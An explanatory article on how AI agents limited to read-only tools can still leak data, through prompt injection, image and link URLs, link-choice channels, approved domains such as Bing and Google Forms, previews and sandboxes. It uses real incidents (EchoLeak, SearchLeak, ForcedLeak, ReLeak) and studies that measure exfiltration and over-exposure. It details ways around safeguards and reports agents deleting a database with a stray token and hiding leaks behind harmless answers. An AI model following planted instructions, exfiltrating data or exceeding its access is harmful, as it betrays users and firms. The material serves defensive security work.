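# Data leakage, targeted phishing and inference of group membership from AI agents with read-only access

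## What read-only access restricts and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop to carry out a task. A tool might search a mailbox, query a database or open a web page. A firm that connects an agent to its records may cautiously limit it to read-only access, which lets the agent retrieve data through a tool but not create, change, send or delete anything with it. An agent with this access cannot wipe a folder or email the wrong client, but it can still pass on what it reads. It can expose sensitive data to people who have no right to it, or give a fraudster the details that make a phishing message (one that poses as coming from a trusted sender) convincing. It can also reveal that a particular person belongs to a protected group, one defined by a legally protected characteristic such as religion, disability, ethnicity or sexual orientation.

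### A staff assistant and one request

A hypothetical firm of 400 people gives its staff an AI assistant. The assistant can read the mail, calendar and shared files of the employee who is asking. It can query a human resources (HR) statistics tool that uses personnel records but returns only counts. It can also search the web and fetch pages, but it has no tool for sending, editing or deleting.

| Tool | What the model puts into the call | Who receives the call | What comes back |
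|---|---|---|---|
| Mail search | Search words, dates | The firm's mail server | Messages from the employee's mailbox |
| Calendar | A range of dates | The firm's calendar server | The employee's appointments |
| Shared files | Search words or a file name | The firm's file server | Text of files the employee can open |
| HR statistics | A question with filters, such as department | HR's server | A count |
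| Web search | Search words | An outside search company | Titles, extracts and addresses |
| Web fetch | A web address | Whoever runs the site at that address | The text of the page |

Suppose an employee in purchasing asks an agent to find a hotel near the supplier she is visiting on Tuesday. The program around the model first assembles a context, which is all the text the model has before it at one time. In this case, the context contains the firm's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and her question. The model then produces a call, a short structured text that names the calendar tool and gives Tuesday's date. The model has no direct access to the calendar, so the program sends the call to the calendar server and adds the appointments it returns to the context. The model now has the supplier's name but no street address, so its next call searches her mail. The search returns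 a long exchange between her and her manager that contains both the supplier's address and the highest unit price the firm will pay. The model then calls for a web search and fetches a hotel page. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of another call.

The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, uses the same sequence of call and result. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes each message in that sequence. The standard is widely used. In July 2026, its team reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

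The agent needed only one line of that email exchange to find the hotel, but its context contains the whole exchange, along with her other appointments for Tuesday and some text written by a hotel's web designer.

### Integrity without confidentiality

Security engineers distinguish integrity (data stays unaltered) from confidentiality (data stays with those who have a right to it). Read-only access protects integrity. As long as the servers refuse changes, the firm's messages and files stay as they were, however badly the model misreads its task and whoever is influencing it. Read-only access does much less to protect confidentiality. It blocks some ways of leaking data, such as getting the assistant to forward an email, but the assistant still has its reading tools, and a request to read data can also send data out.

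Web fetch can leak data because a program can't open a web page without sending a server the page's address. Whoever runs the site can log every address requested, and an address can contain almost any text after the domain name. If the assistant requests a page on a stranger's site and the address ends in "ceiling-14-20", the stranger learns the firm's top price, even if the page doesn't exist. Nothing at the firm has changed, so integrity is intact. A web search similarly sends its search words to the search company. All six of the assistant's tools start a read by sending a message, and web search and web fetch send theirs outside the firm.

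### The protocol's read-only label

The maker of a Model Context Protocol tool can label it with `readOnlyHint`. According to the protocol's schema, the value "true" means that the tool "does not modify its environment", which concerns only integrity. A separate label, `openWorldHint`, covers contact with outside entities, and the schema's example of a tool with such contact is web search. The maker of a web fetch tool can therefore truthfully label it read-only, and that label would be no evidence about where data goes.

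Nothing in the protocol enforces the label either. The label is named as a hint, and the Model Context Protocol specification says client programs must treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the read-only label in the July 2026 revision of the specification. The protocol's overview also states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles.

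In a March 2026 blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol pointed out that a server can claim to be read-only and still delete files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They advised anyone who needs a guarantee against exfiltration (unauthorised data transfer) to use network controls or sandboxing, which means running the software in a sealed-off environment. They also recalled that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, had asked during the original review what a client program could do with a flag it could not trust. The compromise was to keep the flags and let each client decide how much to rely on them. A Model Context Protocol interest group counts six proposals to change the current set of flags.

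A firm that runs its own servers behind a login has reason to believe the read-only labels its developers wrote, but the restriction itself still comes from the permissions of the account that the agent uses. The specification allows a server to offer each caller only the tools that the caller's credentials permit. If the server also refuses write requests from that account, it has enforced read-only access regardless of the labels. Anyone told that an agent "is read-only" should therefore ask whether the phrase describes the account or just the label.

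The read-only label can make a leak harder to notice. The maintainers give the example that a client might skip the confirmation dialog for a tool marked read-only. But the specification advises clients to show users a tool's inputs before calling it, to avoid exfiltration. For web fetch, skipping the dialog conflicts with that advice, because the employee might have spotted a price in the web address shown there.

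### Text that the model obeys

The assistant has no reason to request an address with a price in it unless an outsider gives it one. Prompt injection is text that an outsider places in a source (anything the agent can read) and that the model obeys as an instruction. The software developer Simon Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he coined the term after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field and the database runs them. Both attacks depend on a system that mixes trusted and untrusted text. In the hotel request, the firm's instructions, the employee's question, her manager's emails and the hotel's page all enter one context, and the model cannot reliably tell which text it should obey. If the hotel's page includes an instruction for AI assistants to put the guest's recent correspondence into a certain address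 and open it, the model may comply.

Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outside. The staff assistant meets all three with only read tools. The mailbox is private, but it also contains untrusted content because anyone can email an employee. Web fetch brings in more untrusted content and can send data out in the addresses it requests. The protocol's maintainers conclude that anyone who approves tools one at a time has to consider the risk of the session as a whole, because whether an email search tool is safe depends on what else the agent has.

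Willison lists seventeen reports of such attacks against named products between April 2023 and June 2025, including one on Microsoft 365 Copilot known as EchoLeak. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the specific route through which data got out. These reports show that the attack is possible against real products, but they don't measure how often it succeeds against current models. Willison says only that there is a "very good chance", since the same model can respond differently to the same text.

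Willison argues that even a low rate of successful attacks is not good enough, because attackers keep looking for the attempt that gets through. Vendors sell filters that supposedly catch 95% of attacks, but on this argument the rest can't be handled with a safety margin, as engineers handle weak materials, because materials don't search for a way to fail. This seems right when attackers can easily try many times, as they can by email. Willison therefore recommends removing one of the conditions altogether, and considers outside communication generally the easiest to remove.

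Restricting which addresses an agent can open does not always prevent it from leaking data. Willison's *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* describes a July 2026 case in which Ayush Paul extracted private details from Anthropic's Claude, which had memories of past conversations and a web fetch tool. To keep Claude from composing an address with stolen data in it, Anthropic had limited the tool to addresses that the user had typed or a web search had returned. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and posted a notice there instructing AI assistants to find their user's profile by navigating letter by letter. Claude spelled out the user's name by choosing links, and the attack also obtained the user's home city and employer. Paul had written every address in advance, but Claude's choices among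 them revealed the information. One choice out of 26 equally likely links conveys about 4.7 bits. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

### Two older problems

Computer scientists knew about this kind of leak long before language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The customer can limit what the service may read and modify, but the service may still send its input to its owner. The confinement problem is how to prevent a program from transmitting information to anyone except its caller. Lampson noted that a leak generally leaves the customer no evidence, unlike a miscalculation, which leaves a wrong answer.

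One of Lampson's examples is a service that leaks data just by opening files to read. Suppose the operating system does not let one program write to a file while another has it open. To send a bit, the service either opens a file for reading or leaves it closed. A program belonging to the service's owner then tries to open the same file for writing, and learns the bit from whether the attempt succeeds. Two more files serve as clocks to keep the programs synchronized, so given enough time the service can send any amount of data. Paul's alphabet of links uses the same kind of channel, but each read can carry more than one bit.

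Lampson's remedies also apply to the assistant. Total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, is sufficient but impractical. A milder rule lets a confined program call others if each is trusted or itself confined. The assistant's calendar server could satisfy that rule, but a stranger's web server cannot, because the firm neither trusts nor controls it. Under Lampson's principle of "masking", the caller determines everything that the program puts into its permitted and covert channels. Anthropic's address rule comes close to this, but it failed when the model, rather than the user, chose which link to follow.

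The analogy is incomplete because in Lampson's story the service's owner wants the data and wrote the program to get it, whereas the staff assistant's supplier may not want the data and the attacker may have written only an email. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Hardy, shows how a program can be misused without its supplier intending it. At the timesharing company Tymshare, a compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the company's billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write debugging output there. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the bills. The compiler had authority from two sources, its home directory and its user, and no way to keep them separate.

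The damage in Hardy's case was to integrity, and read-only access would have prevented it. But the same mistake can happen with reading. The author of a hostile email cannot open the employee's files, but the assistant can, and it may do so on the author's behalf. The HR statistics tool creates the same problem inside the firm, because it can read personnel records that the employee asking the question may not see. Hardy's solution was for the compiler to present the specific authority meant for each operation. This was feasible because the compiler's code had separate steps for writing statistics and debugging output. A model working from one mixed context has no such division, so the software around it has to impose one.

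### Leaks with and without an attacker

Data can also leak without planted text, when an employee asks for something she should not get. For example, somebody might have shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole firm by mistake years ago without anyone noticing. The assistant can now find it for anyone who asks what a colleague earns. A manager could also ask the HR tool for counts over smaller and smaller groups until one contains a single person, and so learn who has declared a disability. This is inference, which means deriving a fact that no source states from facts that the sources do state. Neither case requires an outsider or web access, so removing web fetch would not prevent them.

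An agent can also over-disclose, revealing more than the task needs or revealing it to the wrong person, with no attacker involved. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of the Model Context Protocol's security, describes a model that gets a tool's parameters wrong and sends sensitive data to a public log. If the employee asks the staff assistant for a briefing to forward to the supplier, it might include the price ceiling from her manager's email. It might also include her travel dates and her manager's name, which a fraudster who later obtained the briefing could use in a false invoice. Experiments with personalised phishing give some idea of how useful such details would be. The assistant could also find Friday prayers in her calendar and add "with prayer room" to its hotel search. The query would hint at an employee's religion to the search company, and she might never learn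 that the assistant sent it.

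## List what the agent can read and who can write there

To judge whether the staff assistant's access is safe, a firm should first list the sources the assistant can read. For each source, whoever is responsible for the agent records what the source holds, whose permissions apply, how sensitive each field in a record is (such as an email's sender or a contract's price), and who can add text to the source. The first three entries help show what could leak and to whom, and the last shows where a prompt injection could get in.

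### Whose permissions apply

When the assistant searches the shared files, the file server checks the permissions of the account making the request. If the assistant uses the asking employee's account, it can open only what she can open. But developers often find it simpler to use a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If the firm's file search ran on one service account with access to every folder, a receptionist could get answers from the finance director's files, because the server would check only the service account's permissions. The HR statistics tool deliberately works this way, so an employee can't see a colleague's record only because the tool is restricted to returning counts.

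Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that agents built in customer-relationship software and project trackers often run on employee credentials and bypass the firm's device and identity controls. If a manager builds such an agent on her own login and shares it, her team may be able to read whatever she can. The inventory should therefore list the account the agent uses to read each source.

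### Effective permissions

Even an ordinary employee's account can usually open more than anyone intended. Its effective permissions cover everything it can open, including through group memberships, rights that files inherit from their folders, and links that work for anyone in the firm. Suppose the employee in purchasing has 300 files of her own, 2,000 in her department's folders, and 9,000 that colleagues have shared with all staff. She might say that she works with a few hundred files, but the assistant can search all 11,300, including the salary spreadsheet that was shared by mistake.

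She already had permission to open that spreadsheet, but she would have had to know it existed or come across the folder by chance. The assistant can find it for her by searching for "salary", then "pay bands", then "compensation", and reading whatever comes back. This can happen even when she isn't trying to find out what her colleagues earn. If she asks for help preparing for her own pay review, a search for relevant files may bring their salaries into the assistant's context.

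The same thing happens with passwords. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed credentials and so has a commercial interest in the matter, warns that a coding agent operates as its user and might find a powerful access token (a string that lets a program log in) in a configuration file from six months ago. A human developer would probably recognise that the token was unrelated to the job, but the agent may simply use it. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) describes a real case that closely matches this warning, in which a coding agent at the software company PocketOS ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. The staff assistant has no tool that could delete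 a database, but the coding agent found the token just by reading, and the staff assistant could find a password the same way if IT had left one in a shared folder.

The firm can find these files by creating a test account with the rights of a new employee who belongs to no department, and searching from it for words such as "salary", "passport", "diagnosis" and "password". Anything that turns up is probably open to all 400 staff. A written access policy won't reveal these files, because it describes what people were supposed to share. The firm can then repeat the search with an account from each department, since purchasing and finance will each have different mistakes. Correcting the sharing settings is worthwhile whether or not the firm keeps the assistant.

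### Fields as well as tools

The inventory has to cover everything the tools return, because they commonly return a whole file or record when the task needs one line of it. A list with only a word or two about each tool can look complete and still omit the most important information. For example, "Shared files: search and read" accurately describes the assistant's access but leaves out that a contract in those files contains a bank account number.

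Configuration files, for example, often contain passwords a few lines away from harmless settings. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports a case from November 2026 on the technology news site TechRadar. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it collected all the variables set on the computer and leaked live passwords. Its output also stated that it had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions and leaked production passwords and HR tokens.

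TechRadar tags the November article with the names of NordLayer, a security company, and its product AI Scout. An earlier TechRadar article, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), describes AI Scout as a single view of a firm's AI tools, prompts and agents. NordLayer therefore sells a remedy for the kind of problem the November article describes. The headline also relies on the assistant's "confession", and a model's account of its own actions is weaker evidence than a log of the files it opened. The case plausibly illustrates how whole-file reading goes wrong, but it can't show how common the problem is.

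Configuration files can contain working credentials. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in configuration files related to the Model Context Protocol on public GitHub, and verified that 2,117 of them were valid. Some quickstart guides tell developers to paste credentials into these files. A firm whose developers follow those guides may have similar credentials in its internal folders, and an inventory that lists the files only as "settings" would not show them.

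### How often agents pass on extra fields

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, measured what happens after a tool returns too much. In their motivating example, a user asks an agent to email the date and amount of a payment to an auditor. The file reader returns the whole transaction record, and the agent emails the card number and security code as well. The paper calls this data over-exposure and defines it in terms of sets:

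over-exposed = (sent − (intended ∪ necessary)) ∩ retrieved

This is the data the agent retrieved and sent on, except for anything the user meant to send and anything the task required.

The researchers collected 6,675 tools from MCP.so, a public marketplace, and used them to identify four typical settings, including office collaboration. They then built and tested an agent for each setting. The four agents had 233 functions in total. AgentRaft, the researchers' testing program, worked out which functions could pass data to which others, and tested 474 paths from a function that reads user data to one that sends data to a third party. For each path, it wrote five requests asking the agent to send certain fields of a record, and logged whether other fields were sent too.

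Three language models then voted on whether the agent could have fulfilled the request without each extra field. To check the votes, the researchers labelled the fields in a sample of 400 requests by hand. About 97% of the fields that the vote flagged as over-exposed were also marked by hand, and the vote caught about 98% of the fields marked by hand. Each model judging alone missed roughly a tenth of the fields marked by hand in the office setting. Whether a field is necessary remains partly a matter of opinion, and two researchers who labelled fields independently reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement.

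On the four purpose-built agents, the researchers confirmed over-exposure on 295 of the 474 paths, or 62%. They also ran five existing agents through the same paths:

| What the researchers counted | Over-exposed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, over all five agents | 759 | 2,337 | 32.48% |
| Individual requests | 2,896 | 11,009 | 26.31% |
| Fields sent, in affected requests only | 12,219 | 15,356 | 79.57% |

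An earlier version of the paper reported over-exposure on 57.07% of paths and in 65.42% of all transmitted fields. The revised version replaces both figures. The two field percentages are not comparable because the new one excludes requests that sent nothing extra.

These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary office requests go wrong. The researchers designed every test to include data the agent could over-expose, and they counted a path as affected if even one of its five requests failed. All five existing agents also ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the result for Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, doesn't measure how Anthropic's models behave. Using a single model isolated the effect of the software around it, which was large. Claude Code over-exposed data in 11.67% of requests, compared with 33.60% for OpenAI's Codex.

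Unlike all of these agents, the staff assistant can't send email or chat messages. The percentages therefore don't apply to it, but the first step of each path does. Lin and colleagues attribute over-exposure partly to tools that return a broad range of data so they can serve many tasks. The assistant's mail search does this when it returns the manager's entire exchange to supply one street address.

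### How outside text reaches internal sources

The last entry may need to include people without a login. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration by Zenity Labs, a security research group, in which an outsider without an account got instructions into a firm's internal ticket system. Many firms connect Zendesk, which handles customer support, to Jira, which tracks work for developers, so that an email to the support address automatically becomes a Jira ticket. The attacker's email looked like an error report, with the instructions encoded in a supposed error value. A developer then asked Cursor, an AI code editor connected to Jira, to look at the ticket. Cursor decoded the text and, at least some of the time, followed the instructions, searching the firm's code for a login token and sending it out in a web address.

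Each step in this chain was ordinary. The support desk has to accept email from strangers, and the developer opened a ticket in a system that only staff can log in to. But the automatic conversion had removed the visible sign that the text came from outside. The attacker also avoided calling the token a credential, because models often refuse a plain request to steal one.

Cursor's makers replied that this was a known issue and advised users to connect only to servers that access trusted content. Willison considers this advice difficult to follow because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. The Zenity case supports his objection, since a developer who followed the advice could easily have approved Jira. Nothing about Jira itself shows that a support mailbox feeds it.

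Other researchers have planted instructions through different routes. Noma Security put them in a public Salesforce form for collecting sales leads, and they took effect when an employee asked Salesforce's agent about the lead. More recently, Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reported that Tenet Security had hijacked coding assistants with a single fake bug report. To find such routes, the person making the inventory has to identify what automatically writes text to each source, and then what feeds those systems.

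### The staff assistant's inventory

The table below applies these questions to the assistant. Sensitivity is high if someone could do harm with the field alone, medium if the harm depends on combining it with other facts, and low if the field is already public. The last column marks sources of medium or high sensitivity where outsiders can add text.

| Source | Fields that come back | Whose permissions | Sensitivity | Who can put text there | Sensitive and open to outsiders |
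|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Sender, subject, date | Asking employee's | Medium | Anyone who has her address | **Yes** |
| Mailbox | Message text, attachments | Asking employee's | High: price ceiling, sick notes | Anyone who has her address | **Yes** |
| Calendar | Time, place | Asking employee's | Medium: travel plans | Anyone who can send her an invitation, if the calendar adds invitations automatically | **Yes** |
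| Calendar | Title, guests, notes | Asking employee's | High: Friday prayers, clinic visits | Same as above | **Yes** |
| Shared files, department | Full text | Asking employee's | High: contracts, bank details | Colleagues, and suppliers whose documents colleagues save | **Yes** |
| Shared files, all staff | Full text | Asking employee's, through firm-wide sharing | High: the salary spreadsheet | All staff, and outsiders whose documents they save | **Yes** |
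| HR statistics | A count | The tool's service account | High when the count is small | HR and staff can change the records, but only a number comes back | No |
| Web search | Titles, extracts, addresses | None needed | Low | Anyone who publishes a page | No |
| Web fetch | Page text | None needed | Low | Whoever runs the site, and often its users | No |

The mailbox is the entry people are most likely to misclassify. It sits on the firm's server behind the employee's password, so a hurried inventory might call it "internal, trusted", even though anyone can email her. Willison describes an attack on the email product Superhuman in which a user asked only for a summary of recent mail. One hostile message caused the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical information, to a form the attacker controlled.

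Even an ordinary phishing message may be enough to make an agent leak data. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Itay Yashar of the security company Varonis gave an email agent a Gmail inbox containing made-up credentials and customer data, then ran four phishing simulations to see whether classic techniques would work on agents. The agent leaked mock cloud-service keys and customer records.

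A "yes" in the last column means one source can supply both the hostile instruction and the data worth stealing. A source marked "no" can still be risky. Web pages hold nothing private, but a hostile page can contain instructions for the model to search the mailbox, as in the hotel example. The HR tool is safer in this respect because a bare number can't carry an instruction, although the employee who asks for the number may learn something she shouldn't.

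The answers can also change even if nobody changes the assistant. Suppose the firm's sales team later sets up a web form for complaints that saves each submission as a document in an all-staff folder. The assistant's tools and permissions are the same as before, but any member of the public can now write to the shared files it reads. The firm therefore needs to review the inventory whenever somebody adds a tool or connects a new form, mailbox or outside service to a source that the assistant reads.

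## Find the ways data can leave without a write tool

After listing its sources, the firm needs to list its outlets, which are any paths by which information in the context can reach someone who should not have it. Most outlets depend on a web request with data in its address. The request may come from the agent's fetch tool, the employee's browser, or another company's server that handles the answer later, so a firm that examines only the agent's tools will miss some outlets.

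### Addresses the agent fetches

An agent can leak data most directly through its own fetch tool. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration by the security team at Brave, a browser maker, against Fellou, a browser with a built-in agent. The user asked Fellou only to visit a certain page. The page contained instructions to open the user's Gmail, read the title of a recent email, and open a web address containing that title. Fellou followed them, which sent the title out of the user's account.

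*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of attack works on one small model, qwen2.5:7b. The agent had a tool for making web requests and a made-up secret placed directly in its context. Each user message asked for a summary of a page, and the software automatically added the page's text to the context. An instruction hidden in the page's title, description, body or link text told the agent to make a web request containing the secret, supposedly as a routine check.

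Half the runs used a direct link to the page and half reached it through redirects. In half the runs, the instruction also told the agent to split the secret into four pieces and send each in a separate request. The researchers ran each of the 16 resulting combinations 30 times. Requests reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1% (the paper's abstract gives about 89%). In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent sent nothing to the attacker's server.

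In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so checking only the answer would have missed them. An attacker can explicitly instruct the agent to give a harmless answer. In the Jira attack on Cursor, the planted text included an instruction to say only that someone had fixed a timeout.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. On average, 99% of unsplit attacks produced a request, compared with 77% of split ones. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 97% of unsplit runs and 26% of split runs. A filter that examines requests one at a time may let every piece through, because four characters of an access key look much like any other short code in an address. The 77% counts every run that sent at least one request, so the attacker may have received the complete secret less often.

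These rates don't show how often a current product would leak. Lan and colleagues call their set-up attacker-favourable, because the secret was already in the context and the agent had few standing instructions. They also call the rates a lower bound, because they didn't try to disguise the planted text. They suspect stronger models could be more vulnerable, since such models follow instructions better, but they didn't test any. The finding about harmless answers probably applies more widely, because an agent's tool calls and its final answer are separate outputs.

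### What a choice of links can carry

An operator can forbid the model to construct URLs, but Ayush Paul got around Anthropic's version of that rule by giving the model a link for each letter of the alphabet. According to Willison, Paul's site showed the planted text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the site would have had trouble spotting it. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the flaw internally.

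The amount of data that such a site can extract is easy to calculate. Suppose every page has *n* links and the agent follows *k* of them in turn. There are *n*^*k* possible routes, and the site's log shows which one the agent took. The route can therefore convey up to

log₂(*n*^*k*) = *k* × log₂(*n*) bits.

With Paul's 26 links, each fetch can send log₂(26), or about 4.7, bits. To send one of *N* possible values using *n* links, the attacker needs *k* fetches, where *k* is the smallest whole number for which *n*^*k* is at least *N*.

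| What the attacker wants | Possible values | Bits | Fetches with 10 links per page | Fetches with 26 links per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one employee has declared a disability | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Which of 400 employees sent a complaint | 400 | 8.6 | 3 | 2 |
| A price ceiling below £100, to the penny | 10,000 | 13.3 | 4 | 3 |
| A nine-digit identity number | 1,000,000,000 | 29.9 | 9 | 7 |
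| Any eight letters | about 209 billion | 37.6 | 12 | 8 |

If each page has ten links labelled 0 to 9, the agent sends a nine-digit number in nine fetches, one digit per fetch. The attacker doesn't have to prepare a billion pages, because the server can generate each page when the request arrives. The table leaves out the fetch that loads the first page and assumes the model never follows a wrong link, so a real attack might take more fetches.

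A 2,000-character address that the model composes freely from 64 symbols can carry 12,000 bits, roughly 2,550 times as much as one choice among 26 links. Forbidding composed addresses therefore protects a long email exchange well, because spelling it out through link choices would take thousands of fetches, but it does little to protect a short fact such as a price or a diagnosis.

A limit on the number of fetches has the same weakness. Willison quotes a sample configuration for Anthropic's fetch tool that allows five uses. If the first use loads the attacker's front page, the other four can encode any one of 26⁴, or 456,976, values. That is enough to identify one employee out of 400 and report ten yes-or-no facts about her.

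### Images in the answer

An agent with no web access can leak data through the chat window that displays its answer. Many chat windows accept Markdown, a plain-text notation that can embed an image by its web address. An attacker can plant instructions for the model to end its answer with an image whose address contains private data. When the chat window displays the answer, the employee's browser requests the image from that address, and the attacker's server logs the request. This works even if the server returns no image and the employee clicks nothing.

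The address can also belong to an ordinary link, so that the data leaves when the user clicks it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of this older attack. The research team Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by the time it became public in June. Fortune (2025) described it as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim did not have to click anything or interact with the attacker's message.

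Images can also load outside the chat window. Willison reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. The messages could contain images from outside servers, and opening a message sent a request to each server, so data could leak even though the email went only to the user. An image's address could include a OneDrive download link that works without a login. An attacker who received that short link could download the whole file, so the attacker can get far more data than the leaked message itself contains.

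Software can remove images from an answer to prevent leaks, but this works only if it happens before the browser requests them. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Varonis got past such a safeguard in Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site that contained instructions in the place meant for search words, and Copilot followed them. It searched the victim's mailbox and began an answer that included an image whose address contained the title of an email. Microsoft's software converted the image code into harmless text only after Copilot had finished the answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image.

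Taler points out that email titles often contain security codes, so leaking even a title can be harmful. An attacker trying to log in to one of the victim's accounts could trigger a code and then collect it from the leaked title.

Varonis later found CoSnitch, another one-click attack, in the consumer version of Copilot. The United Nations University (UNU) explains that the researchers kept asking Copilot why it had blocked an action until it told them how to get around the block. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the attack combined crafted links with false entries in Copilot's memory, which persists between conversations. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw on its servers. The memory entries matter when listing the ways data can leave because the text that causes a leak may come from an earlier conversation, which the user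 may have forgotten.

### Approved domains that pass data on

A website can use a content security policy to list the domains from which the browser may load images. This stops an image request from going directly to an unlisted server, but data can still leak if a listed domain forwards it to another server or stores it where the attacker can read it.

In the SearchLeak attack, the forwarding domain was Bing. Microsoft's policy allowed images from Bing, whose image search accepts the address of a picture and fetches that picture itself. The attacker wrote a Bing address that contained a second address, which led to the attacker's server and included the stolen title. The browser allowed the request because it went to Bing, and Bing's server then fetched the second address. The victim's browser never contacted the attacker, so its list of approved domains did not stop the leak. Security engineers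 call this server-side request forgery, and Taler notes that the technique is more than a decade old.

Superhuman's mail assistant leaked data through Google Forms. Willison traces the fault to a rule that allowed images from the Google domain that hosts Forms. An attacker can create a form there, and Google saves an entry when someone requests a URL containing the answers. When the browser requested an image from such a URL, it submitted the stolen text as a form entry. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the fault.

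In the ForcedLeak attack of September 2025, Noma Security planted instructions in a sales-lead form for Salesforce's agent to retrieve the leads' email addresses and then include an image whose URL contained them. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but the registration of one had expired, so Noma's researchers registered it and found the leads' data in their server's log. Salesforce corrected its list of approved domains and added a mechanism to stop its agent from producing links to untrusted ones.

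The agent's own network access can have the same problem. By default, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, could contact only listed domains. One of them was Anthropic's service for developers, where any customer can store files. The security firm PromptArmor planted instructions that included an access key for the attacker's account, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. Willison's January 2026 post about this does not mention a fix. In November 2025, a similar list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included webhook.site, a service that records incoming requests for anyone who sets up an inbox there.

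The people who approved Bing, Google and Anthropic presumably asked whether each company was trustworthy. They also needed to ask whether a stranger could receive data there, either with an account or, in Bing's case, without one.

Bing became an outlet again a few months later. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026) disclosed three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak*. Simonovich wrote for Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim Labs, the team that had found EchoLeak. All three attacks began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. When the victim next asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot read the email and followed the instructions in it (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*).

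One of these attacks also used an image to send the data through Bing, but it didn't need the click that SearchLeak required. Varonis announced in June that Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak. Cato then reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed the Bing flaw on 15 November.

### Requests from other software

When somebody posts a link, many chat programs or their servers fetch the page's title and picture for a preview, often before anyone clicks. Suppose the staff assistant's answer contains a link with private data in its address, and the employee pastes the answer into her team's chat. Fetching the preview sends the data to the link's owner. The agent has finished its work by then, so a log of its tool calls would not include this request.

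A ReLeak attack used a similar delay. Copilot had become able to save Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and the planted email made it save one with a link that contained confidential data. Microsoft's servers later processed the file in the background and contacted the link's address. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that in Cato's tests the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. Microsoft fixed this flaw on 11 November.

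Previews can also bring in hostile text. Lan and colleagues point out that some assistants automatically fetch any link mentioned in a conversation and add the page's title and description to the context. The user may never have asked the assistant to read that page, and a browser normally doesn't display the description. One preview feature can therefore supply an attacker's instruction while another, in a different program, sends out the data.

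The remaining ReLeak attack used the sandbox where Copilot runs short programs, rather than a link or an image. Antipov notes that Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic can enter or leave this sandbox. Cato's researchers broke that isolation and sent data straight to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 September. A firm should list the sandbox as a possible outlet for data and find out how the vendor enforces its isolation.

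### Search words

An outside attacker usually can't see the words of a web search, so search can leak data to fewer parties than fetch can. But the search company sees them, and they can reveal business secrets as well as personal details like the request for a prayer room. For example, a search for a supplier's name and "contract termination" could reveal a decision the firm hasn't announced.

The danger is greater if an attacker runs the search service. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) hid stolen data in requests that looked like ordinary searches, although they had deliberately trained the model to do this. Over-disclosure is the more likely problem for the staff assistant.

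### Arguments passed to third-party tools

The data a model puts into a tool call is known as the tool's arguments. If another company runs the tool, that company receives them. A translation service, for example, has to receive the text it translates. But a tool's maker can also ask for far more data than the job requires.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak*, studied how a malicious toolmaker could do this through a tool's name and description alone. An agent relies on these to choose a tool and decide what to send it. A description might present the tool as the standard first step for every email request and say it needs the user's full message to work correctly. The description doesn't tell the model to ignore other instructions or to steal anything.

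The researchers trained a language model to write such descriptions by trial and error. In each of 300 rounds, the model produced 512 candidates, and the researchers tried each one on a simulated user. A candidate scored nothing if the agent didn't choose the tool. If the agent did choose it, the candidate scored 1, plus up to 1 more depending on how closely the arguments matched the text the attacker wanted. They then tested the finished descriptions on 200 new simulated users:

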